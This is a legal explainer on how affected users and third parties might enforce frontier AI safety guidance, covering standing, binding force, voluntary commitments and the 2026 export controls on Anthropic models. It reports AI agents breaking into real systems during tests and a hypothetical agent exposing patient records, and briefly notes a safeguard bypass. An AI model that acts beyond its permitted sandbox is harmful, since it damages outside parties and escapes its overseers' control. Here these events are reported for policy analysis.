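# Enforcing Government Guidance on Frontier AI Safety: What Affected Users and Third Parties Can Do

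## What the guidance is and who might want to enforce it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) defines them as models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities ...", so the category changes as models improve. Frontier developers are the companies that train these models. Since 2023 governments have given them plenty of advice on testing, security and disclosure but have passed few laws on these subjects. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage the risks were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices.

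Guidance is a government statement of what developers or officials should do that does not claim to bind them by law. A binding rule is a statute, regulation or order that a court will enforce as law. Guidance may still give a court some basis for enforcement if a statute refers to it or a company copies it into its own public promises. Many developers also publish a safety framework, a document explaining how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. Several of the government texts mainly ask companies to write one.

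### The main documents

- The US voluntary testing framework comes from Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability, so an outsider may be unable to tell whether the framework covers a given model. Officials have also kept the framework private, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

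- The White House Accord on Super Intelligence dates from 29 September 2026. Its signatories accepted four layers of control, from internal monitoring to board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. In December the six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX) agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Nothing fixes when the auditors must finish, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out.

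- The AI Risk Management Framework comes from NIST, the US standards agency, and offers organisations of any kind a method for identifying and managing AI risks. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, list it among the voluntary measures, which carry no penalty for those who ignore them.

- The UK's "Emerging processes for frontier AI safety" appeared on 27 October 2023, days before the first AI Safety Summit. It describes nine practices, including model evaluation and security controls, and disclaims being policy that anyone must enact.

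- The Seoul commitments of May 2024 bear the names of twenty companies. Each promised to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and in the extreme case not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below them, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

- The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a binding statute behind it, the EU AI Act. Developers can sign the Code as a way of demonstrating that they comply with the Act, and signatories must then supply a safety framework to the EU's AI Office, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, explain.

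### The clinic example

The following case is invented. Call it the clinic example.

Suppose a frontier developer is testing an AI agent, a model that can act on its own, for instance by running programs and opening network connections. A misconfiguration gives the agent access to the internet. The agent enters a medical clinic's booking system and exposes 40,000 patient records, which costs the clinic $600,000. Government guidance had advised developers to isolate their test environments, and the developer says on its website that it follows that guidance. An association of 200,000 patients fears a similar incident.

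The clinic has a bill to pay. The patients have lost control of private information, though many may never lose money as a result. The association can point only to possible future harm. On these facts, none of them has a contract with the developer, whereas a paying user of its products would at least have terms of service to argue over.

Most of this happened in 2026, to other victims. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model hunts for a hidden item in a fictional company's network. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online without Anthropic or its partner knowing. Anthropic found three such incidents in 141,006 test runs. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world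 systems during testing* (2026), the systems belonged to three organisations, and the models involved included one that Anthropic never meant to release. By September Anthropic had counted four incidents.

### What a claimant needs

Anyone who wants to hold a government or a developer to guidance needs five things.

1. A text with some legal relevance. The advice to isolate test environments need not be binding to be useful to the clinic. It might help to show what a careful developer does, or it might count as a promise once the developer has repeated it on its website.

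2. Standing, which is the connection to a dispute that a person must show before a court will hear the claim. The clinic's $600,000 makes this fairly easy for the clinic. The association, with a fear and no loss, has a much harder time.

3. A cause of action, meaning a legal ground that entitles the claimant to a remedy if the claimant proves the facts. "The developer ignored government advice" is not one by itself. Negligence is, and so is breach of certain statutes.

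4. Proof. The clinic has to show what the developer did and that this caused the loss, and the records of the test sit on the developer's machines. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own test records, and Axios reported that it did so only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar event.

5. A remedy that a court can give and that the claimant actually wants. The clinic wants money. The association wants the developer to test differently from now on, which takes an order directed at future conduct.

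A claimant needs all five to win. On the same facts, then, the clinic can have standing but lose because it has no cause of action, and the association can have a plausible complaint but lose because no court will hear it.

The choice of defendant also matters a great deal. A claim against a government concerns officials' conduct, such as withholding the guidance, departing from it, or never checking whether the developer was following it. The main tool is judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. A claimant who wins usually gets an order that the officials disclose something or decide again, and seldom gets compensation. A claim against the developer concerns the company's conduct, with the guidance as part of the evidence, and can end in damages. Suing the developer is the obvious choice for the clinic. The association might reasonably prefer to sue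 the government, since a government that enforced its advice on isolation would protect the association's members against every developer at once.

In public enforcement, a regulator or an attorney general brings the case, chooses which violations to pursue, and often collects a penalty that goes to the state. In private enforcement, the affected person sues. Some statutes allow only officials to enforce them, while others contain a private right of action, which lets people other than the government sue under the statute. An attorney general could win a large fine from the developer in the clinic example without the clinic recovering any of its losses. But an official can also investigate on behalf of 40,000 patients whose individual losses are too small or too uncertain to justify separate lawsuits. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a client note from the law firm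 Crowell & Moring, describes private plaintiffs, state attorneys general and federal regulators as increasingly aggressive in investigating alleged harms from AI.

### How far companies keep promises that nobody enforces

This legal effort would be less worthwhile if companies reliably kept their voluntary commitments. The most detailed test of whether they do covers an older set, the eight commitments on safety, security and public trust that the Biden White House obtained from 15 companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024.

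Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company uses external red-teaming (outsiders who attack a model to find its flaws) and whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats. They searched each of the 16 companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each indicator where they found sufficient evidence. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

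The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average on this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits the company scores it reports. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government.

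A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept its promise, which does not show that the company broke it. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish anything, and they have reasonable security grounds for not disclosing how they protect model weights. The scoring was generous in other respects. Companies that make no image or audio models passed the watermarking indicators automatically, and a company got credit for a constructive step even if it was also doing something that undermined that step. The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed any company's behaviour, since a company might have been red-teaming its models anyway.

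So the 53% is best read as a measure of what an outsider could verify. Before a lawsuit, the clinic would be in roughly the same position, because it too would have to start from what the developer has chosen to publish. But none of the 30 indicators covers isolating test environments, so a developer with a perfect score could still have let its agent reach the booking system.

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to the design of the 2023 commitments, which included no mechanism for monitoring them. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, is harsher about frontier developers' voluntary commitments in general and rates them "failing" on accountability. Rost defines accountability as requiring a body that can see what a company does, demand reasons for it and impose consequences. Rost alone devised the scale and assigned the ratings, but it is hard to dispute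 that nobody can impose consequences.

The Seoul commitments allow a cruder check, which is whether each signatory has published the document it promised. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that eight of the twenty signatories had not, including all three Chinese ones.

The frameworks that companies did publish were thin. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54%. The researchers accept that this is a severe standard for a young industry. They also scored only written commitments, so a company's conduct could be better or worse than its score.

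The wording of the frameworks is probably a bigger obstacle for a claimant than the low marks. Most of them use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for the most important decisions, including whether to pause development. A developer that promised to consider a pause keeps that promise by considering it, even if it decides not to pause.

Developers also change their promises. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 individual commitments through twelve revisions of developers' frameworks. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Where developers had published an account of a revision, a reader who relied on it could not have identified 64% of the material changes, or 30% if it is enough for the account to mention the general type of commitment involved. Weakened commitments were more likely to go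 unidentified than strengthened ones (70% against 52%). Language models did much of the coding, and no second person checked it independently. The coders also disagreed most about what counts as a full announcement, so the direction of these results is more reliable than the exact percentages.

Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file with altered text at the same web address, or under the same version label, without giving it a new version number. Two of those changes were material. Someone who wants to rely on a developer's published promise must be able to show what it said on the day of the harm, so the clinic should save a dated copy of the developer's website before it sends its first letter of complaint.

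## Deciding whether a guidance document binds anyone

Before the clinic can rely on the advice to isolate test environments, it needs to know what legal force that advice had. A document's title is weak evidence of this. American courts have treated some "guidance" as binding, and in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two frontier models while still designing its voluntary framework for such models. The clinic can learn more by checking, in order, who issued the text and under what power, what procedure they followed, what the text requires and of whom, and what happens in practice to those who don't follow it.

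### Power, procedure and wording

A public body can bind private people only if a constitution or a statute gives it the power. The US President commands federal officials, but when President Truman seized private steel mills in 1952, the Supreme Court held in Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer that he needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had it from neither. Executive Order 14409 cites no specific statute for licensing AI models, and the online law journal Just Security concludes that courts would immediately block an attempt to build a permit system without statutory authority. NIST also has little power to bind anyone, since in 2020 Congress told it to write a *voluntary* framework for AI risk. The Commerce Department has stronger authority because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it require licences for exports, and its regulations let it impose that requirement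 on a single company by private letter.

An American agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite public comments and answer the significant ones before it issues a final rule that creates new duties. A document issued without these steps is probably guidance, but not always, because Congress has exempted some binding measures, including export controls, from the procedure.

"Must" and "shall" suggest a duty, while "should" and "may" suggest advice, but it also matters who is supposed to act. Executive Order 14409 uses "shall" often, nearly always for something an official has to do. For example, officials shall design a framework through which developers "would be able to" offer access to their models. Under section 3(c), nothing in the part on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right or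 benefit that any party can enforce against the United States, its officials "or any other person".

Clauses like 5(c) are standard in executive orders. This one prevents the clinic from basing a claim against the government or the developer on the order itself. It does not protect an official who breaks another law while carrying out the order.

The White House Accord's wording makes some commitments firmer than others. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House's account of the December meeting, in which the companies "committed to" the January deadline for minimum internal standards but only "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. A company that aimed for January but finished the review in June would arguably have kept its word. Neither verb creates a legal duty, although "committed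 to" might matter more if someone later sues over a broken promise.

### How American courts sort guidance from rules

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs how federal agencies make rules and how courts review them. Under it, lawyers divide agency texts into three groups.

- A legislative rule creates new duties with the force of law. The agency needs power from Congress to issue one, and normally has to go through public comment. If an agency had used such a power to require isolated test environments, a developer that ignored the requirement would have broken the law.

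- An interpretive rule explains what the agency thinks an existing statute or regulation already means. It needs no public comment, and any duty comes from the underlying law. The Commerce Department's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 did a similar job. In them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a client note from a law firm, the department took the view that remote access to cloud software is not an export.

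- A general statement of policy announces how the agency plans to use its discretion, for instance which violations it will investigate first. It needs no public comment either. When the agency later applies the policy to someone, it has to justify that decision on its merits.

The advice in the clinic example is closest to a policy statement. If the issuing agency has no power over developers, the advice may not even qualify as a policy statement, because the agency has no discretion for it to guide.

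Courts generally hear challenges under the Act only against "final agency action". Under the Supreme Court's test in Bennett v. Spear (1997), the action must be the agency's completed decision rather than a tentative one, and it must determine rights or obligations or have legal consequences. In that case, Oregon ranchers and irrigation districts challenged an opinion in which the Fish and Wildlife Service had advised another agency to keep reservoirs high enough for two endangered species of fish. Although the opinion was nominally advice, it passed the test because following it protected an agency from liability for harming the fish, and departing from it carried a serious legal risk.

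The outcome of a dispute over guidance usually depends on whether the guidance has legal consequences. Two decisions of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which hears many cases against agencies, support different conclusions on that point.

In Appalachian Power v. EPA (2000), power companies and industry groups challenged an Environmental Protection Agency document on how holders of air-pollution permits should monitor their emissions. Its last paragraph described it as guidance only, which no one could rely on to create rights. The court dismissed this paragraph as boilerplate. The judges wrote that the rest of the document "reads like a ukase" (a tsar's decree), and they found that state permitting officials had reason to think the agency would reject permits that did not comply. The court set the whole document aside because the agency had in effect amended its own regulation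 without public comment.

National Mining Association v. McCarthy (2014) concerned the Environmental Protection Agency's guidance on permits for coal mines in Appalachia, which recommended limits on dissolved salts in nearby streams. Mining companies and states argued that the guidance worked as a rule in practice. Judge Kavanaugh, now on the Supreme Court, wrote that the most important factor was the guidance's actual legal effect on the companies. He found that it had none, because permit officials and applicants could lawfully ignore the recommendations and the agency could not bring an enforcement action based on them. Companies might feel pressure to do what they guessed officials wanted, but that pressure did not make the guidance binding. A company that was denied a permit could sue at that point.

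The difference comes partly from the wording of the two documents and partly from evidence of how officials used them. Someone who wants a court to treat AI safety guidance as binding, as the court did in Appalachian Power, needs evidence that officials treat it that way, such as refused permits or threatening letters. The argument is harder to make if the guidance says "should" on every page.

The clinic and the patients' association could also hurt their own position by arguing that the guidance is binding. Industry brought both cases to escape the guidance. A court that finds a document binding in practice will normally strike it down because the agency skipped public comment, so the advice on isolation would be lost instead of becoming enforceable. An affected third party will usually do better to concede that the guidance binds nobody and use it as evidence in another claim.

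Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024) requires judges to decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. Under the Chevron decision of 1984, they had accepted an agency's reasonable reading. They may still find the agency's view helpful if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time, and Congress can still expressly leave a question to an agency's discretion. The change for guidance is smaller than it sounds, because the Supreme Court had already ruled out Chevron deference for most informal documents in 2001. But an agency that stretches an old statute to cover frontier AI, whether by guidance or by regulation, cannot expect judges to defer.

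### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Executive Order 14409 gave officials until 1 August 2026 to design the voluntary framework. On 12 June, ten days after the President signed it, the Commerce Department used its separate export powers against Anthropic. The action concerned Mythos 5, which had strong hacking abilities, and Fable 5, its version for the general public.

The department sent what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it now needs a licence for the exports described. This one, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. The company reportedly had as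 little as ninety minutes to comply, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

A report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards seems to have triggered the controls. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that other public models could do the same. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. A senior White House official anonymously told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". But Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the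 weeks before launch, so voluntary testing had not protected it from a compulsory order.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that, according to Lutnick's letter, Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick warned that the department could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep these commitments.

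The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to confine its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied on 26 June with a preview for about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* called this a "short-term step" and objected to such a process becoming the long-term default. On 8 July, news came that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

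The Commerce Department's authority for its action against Anthropic is doubtful. The letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act on interim controls for emerging technologies, and a regulation on military-intelligence users in listed countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these provisions to cover every foreign person.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, addresses the more basic question of whether access to the model is an export at all. Under the regulations, giving a foreigner inside the United States access to technology counts as an export only if the company "releases" the technology. Someone who types a prompt into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department could respond that users can copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means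 training a rival model on its answers. The essay replies that the same regulations do not treat handing over a program in machine-readable form as this kind of export, even though a determined engineer can work back from it to the source code.

Mayer Brown adds that Congress has been considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if it already had that power. This is weaker evidence, since a pending bill reflects only what its sponsors think. After Loper Bright, the department cannot count on courts to defer to its reading of the statute. It might still claim some deference for its reading of its own regulations, under a separate doctrine that the Supreme Court narrowed in Kisor v. Wilkie (2019). But the Court withheld that deference from new interpretations that take people by surprise, and this one departed from three published opinions.

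No court decided any of this. Legion, an American maker of software for litigators whose developers include Canadians working from Canada, sued on 23 June. It alleged "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm from losing Fable 5, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, and argued that the order exceeded the department's statutory authority. Legion dropped the case after the government rescinded the order, Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. The case would have been difficult anyway, because Congress exempted export controls from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act. Satisfying Bennett v. Spear is therefore not enough, and a challenger must show that the department acted entirely outside its statute or violated the Constitution.

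### Whether the framework amounts to licensing

The administration finished the framework in August but has not made it public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published in the legal journal Lawfare. The open questions included which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

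Conner had made the argument at more length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank. The executive branch now decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. None of these steps creates a licence, but in Conner's view they add up to one. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government shut down a competitor's product, and then waited for approval.

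People with different politics reached the same view. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the centre-right think tank Foundation for American Innovation, described the order as a de facto involuntary preapproval regime and treated the events of June as confirmation. The consultant De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggested that developers complied because they expected to be worse off if they resisted. Even before the request to OpenAI, the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, had wondered whether the Fable ban was a preview of how the administration would regulate AI.

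Section 3(c), however, expressly denies any authority for licensing. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, says the order stops short of formal licensing or preclearance. The Atlantic Council's article strongly criticizes the shutdown but calls the framework entirely voluntary. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. The government compelled one company for less than three weeks, under a different law. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

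The word "licensing" fits Anthropic's position best. Anthropic needed a licence for nineteen days, and the terms that ended this requirement cover future models and include a threat. The timing reasonably suggests that officials coerced OpenAI, but no public document shows that they threatened the company, and it had other reasons to stay on good terms with the government. A developer that declines to join the framework breaks no known legal rule. A court following National Mining Association would probably treat the pressure as having no legal consequence. A court inclined towards Appalachian Power would want proof that officials treat the framework as mandatory, which is hard to collect because outsiders cannot read the document.

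A developer might have a stronger claim under the First Amendment. The Supreme Court held in Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963), and again in National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024), that officials may not use informal threats to suppress speech. Courts have not settled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech.

A real licensing system would be more useful to the clinic and the association than what happened in June. It would have criteria, a written decision that someone could challenge in court, and perhaps conditions that a regulator could enforce, such as isolated test environments. The criteria could be published without revealing secrets. De Mooy points out that export rules for encryption have long included public thresholds, such as key lengths, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe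 deployments, provided that it uses a transparent and fair process set out in statute. The framework described in the order would not have helped the clinic, because it concerns access to models before their release to partners, and the clinic's records leaked during the developer's own testing.

### European soft law and the Code of Practice

A developer that rejects a voluntary text in the European Union can predict the consequences much better, because the main voluntary text there is based on a published statute.

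Under the EU treaties, regulations, directives and decisions bind, while recommendations and opinions have "no binding force". The Court of Justice qualified this in Grimaldi (1989). Salvatore Grimaldi wanted Belgium to treat a hand condition as an occupational disease, and relied on Commission recommendations about which diseases member states should recognise. The Court held that the recommendations gave him no enforceable rights, but that national judges had to consider them, especially where they helped to interpret national law that implemented them or where they supplemented binding EU rules. A European clinic suing an AI developer could therefore insist that the judge consider a relevant recommendation on testing, though the judge could still rule for the developer.

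Whether anyone can challenge such a text depends on the legal route. In FBF v ACPR (2021), the French banking federation objected to European Banking Authority guidelines on how banks should design and oversee retail products, which the French regulator had adopted. The Court of Justice considered the guidelines' wording, their context and the authority's powers, rather than relying on their title. It found that they were not binding, partly because national regulators could decline to comply if they gave reasons. The guidelines therefore could not be challenged directly in an action for annulment. But a national court hearing a live dispute could still ask the Court of Justice whether they were valid, and the Court could strike them down if the authority had exceeded its powers, though in this case it upheld them. European soft law can therefore be challenged indirectly on grounds that US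 courts would often dismiss without reaching the merits.

The EU AI Act sets out the duties behind the Code of Practice and binds every provider of a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. Providers must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Under Articles 53 and 55, a provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (a technical standard the Commission has requested from the EU's standards bodies) is available.

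This falls short of a safe harbour. The Act reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, so the Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the law. Signing mainly offers an easier relationship with the regulator. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and other providers can expect more requests for information. It must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, which can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

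A provider that refuses to sign the Code has to show by other adequate means that it meets the same obligations. Meta refused in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Neither decision removed any duty under the Act. The Code would come closer to a binding rule if the Commission used its power to give it general validity across the Union.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 are even further from being law. They explain how the Commission interprets the Act, including which models count as general-purpose and when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. One of their tests is whether training took more than 10²³ computing operations. The Act itself presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has the high-impact capabilities associated with systemic risk. A provider can argue in court that the 10²³ figure is a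 mistaken reading of the Act, but it needs evidence about its model to rebut the presumption at 10²⁵. A provider that follows the guidelines is unlikely to have trouble with the Commission, which would struggle to justify a fine for conduct that its guidelines approved. However, the Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means and could disagree with both the provider and the Commission.

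### The disclaimer in the British guidance

"Emerging processes for frontier AI safety" says it is not binding, and the rest of the document is consistent with that. The UK government presented it as a reference for companies writing safety policies, and no regulator checks whether companies have adopted its practices.

"Emerging processes" also has no statutory basis, so a frontier developer needs no reason to depart from it. A statutory basis matters a good deal in British law. In R (Munjaz) v Mersey Care NHS Trust (2005), the House of Lords held that a hospital needed cogent reasons to depart from a code of practice on the treatment of psychiatric patients. The code was guidance, but the government had issued it under the Mental Health Act.

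British courts can review even non-binding guidance if it would lead people to break the law. This principle goes back to Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority (1986), and the Supreme Court restated it narrowly in R (A) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (2021). It does not help the clinic, because advice to isolate test environments does not encourage anyone to act unlawfully, and the clinic is complaining that the developer did not follow that advice.

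The table classifies the main documents as of December 2026.

| Document | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Binding on officials only | It directs agencies to act; its own clauses exclude licensing and private rights |
| Voluntary testing framework (August 2026) | Guidance, with pressure behind it | No known law obliges developers to join, but the government restricted one developer's models by other means |
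| Commerce Department letter to Anthropic (12 June 2026) | Binding order until 30 June 2026 | The department imposed a licence requirement under export law; no court ruled on its legality |
| White House request to limit GPT-5.6 | Informal request | OpenAI had no legal duty to agree |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary commitments | Companies agreed to it, and no statute enforces it |
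| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Guidance | Congress asked NIST for a voluntary framework |
| UK "Emerging processes" | Guidance | It disclaims binding effect and has no statute behind it |
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary commitments | Companies made promises, with no penalty for breaking them |
| EU AI Act | Binding rule | It is an EU regulation |
| EU Code of Practice | Guidance tied to a binding rule | Signing is optional, but the duties that it helps a provider to meet are compulsory |
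| Commission guidelines on general-purpose AI | Guidance | They give the Commission's reading of the Act, which the Court of Justice can reject |

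## Standing in United States federal courts

Article III of the US Constitution allows federal courts to decide only "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court reads those words as requiring standing, so a judge has to check for it even when the defendant does not object. The clinic can avoid the requirement by suing the developer in a state court. The patients' association usually cannot avoid it when challenging a federal agency, because such challenges generally belong in federal court.

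The modern test for standing comes from the Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). Environmental groups objected to a rule that freed federal agencies from consulting wildlife officials about projects they funded abroad. To show harm, the groups relied on two members who had visited habitats in Egypt and Sri Lanka and intended to go back. One of them, questioned under oath, could not say when. The Court held that "some day" intentions were not enough and set out the test's three requirements.

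- Injury: the claimant has suffered a harm, or soon will, that is concrete (real rather than abstract) and particularised (it affects the claimant personally).

- Causation: the harm is fairly traceable to the defendant, and does not result from the independent choice of somebody outside the case.

- Redressability: a ruling for the claimant would probably repair or prevent the harm.

A claimant's general allegations are usually enough to defeat an early motion to dismiss. At summary judgment, when a judge may decide the case on written evidence, the claimant needs sworn statements of specific facts. A claimant must also show standing separately for each remedy.

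### The clinic, a worried user and the association

The clinic easily meets all three standing requirements if it sues the developer for money, because it lost $600,000, the developer's agent caused the loss, and damages would repay it. An order telling the developer to isolate its tests is harder to get. Past exposure to illegal conduct does not by itself entitle anyone to an order about the future, so the clinic would have to show that it is likely to be harmed again. It could not show this from one misconfiguration that the developer has since fixed.

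A worried user of the developer's chatbot whose data has not been affected would probably fail every requirement. The closest case is *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii. Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate, asked the court to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company adopted better safety measures. The judge dismissed the complaint because it described what AI "could" or "may" do to local jobs, tourism and the Hawaiian language. Hunt's expertise and years of advocacy did not make those harms personal. An order against OpenAI would also have achieved little because its competitors would still have offered similar systems in the state.

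The judge quoted *Cousart v. OpenAI*, in which a California federal court told plaintiffs with similar fears in 2024 that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". But Hunt got permission to try again. Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025) reported that he filed an amended complaint and a new request for a restraining order that October. OpenAI responded that possible future harms still did not count as injuries, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025).

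The association can sue on behalf of its members if at least one of them would have standing, the case fits the association's purpose, and the members need not take part individually. The last condition normally rules out damages, since each patient would have to prove a separate loss. The association would therefore normally seek an order about future testing, which requires a member who faces a sufficiently likely future harm.

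### Future harm after Clapper and TransUnion

In Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that widened the surveillance of foreigners abroad, fearing that the government would overhear their confidential calls with contacts there. The Supreme Court rejected the claim by five votes to four because the harm was too speculative. It would occur only if officials targeted these particular contacts, used this law rather than another, got a court's approval, succeeded in intercepting the calls, and caught the claimants' side of them. The majority wrote that a future injury had to be "certainly impending", though a footnote conceded that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk". In 2014 the Court presented the two phrases as alternatives, and lower courts have since disagreed about how they differ.

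Some of the Clapper claimants had flown abroad to talk in person, but the Court held that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that is too speculative. A patient who reads about the clinic and buys identity-theft insurance would face the same objection, even if the purchase was sensible.

TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021) matters more to the 40,000 patients whose records the agent exposed. A credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals, and had sent the reports of 1,853 of them to businesses. Those 1,853 could sue for damages over the false label, but the other 6,332, whose files had stayed inside the company, could not. The Court held that a risk of future harm may support a request for a court order if the risk is imminent and substantial. Such a risk supports damages only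 if it also causes a separate, present harm.

The Court also told judges to ask whether a harm resembles one that American courts have traditionally recognised, and listed the disclosure of private information as an example. Patients therefore have a strong case for standing if a stranger read their files. In Bohnak v. Marsh & McLennan (2023), a federal appeals court in New York let a former employee sue after an intruder obtained her Social Security number. Patients have a weaker case if the agent opened the database but nobody looked at the contents, because a developer would argue that a program reading a file discloses nothing until a person sees the result.

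A California federal court also required specific facts in *Thele v. Google* in July 2026. Users complained that Google had switched on its Gemini assistant by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet. According to the legal blog Inside Class Actions, the judge held that allegations about what the tool could do did not show a concrete injury without facts about what it had actually accessed or used. To meet that standard, the patients would again need the developer's test logs.

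### How small a risk is enough

The association's best precedent is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), from the D.C. Circuit, which also decided *Appalachian Power* and *National Mining*. An environmental group argued that an agency rule allowed too much use of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer and so leads to more skin cancer. The industry's expert put a person's added lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer at 1 in 200,000, and the agency's expert put it at 1 in 129,000. The group had nearly 500,000 members. The judges inferred that two to four of them would get cancer because of the rule, and found that the group had standing.

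The period over which risk is measured can decide a case. The same judges had earlier dismissed this one because the annual risk looked trivial, but they changed their minds after the agency's own expert explained that a lifetime figure was more appropriate.

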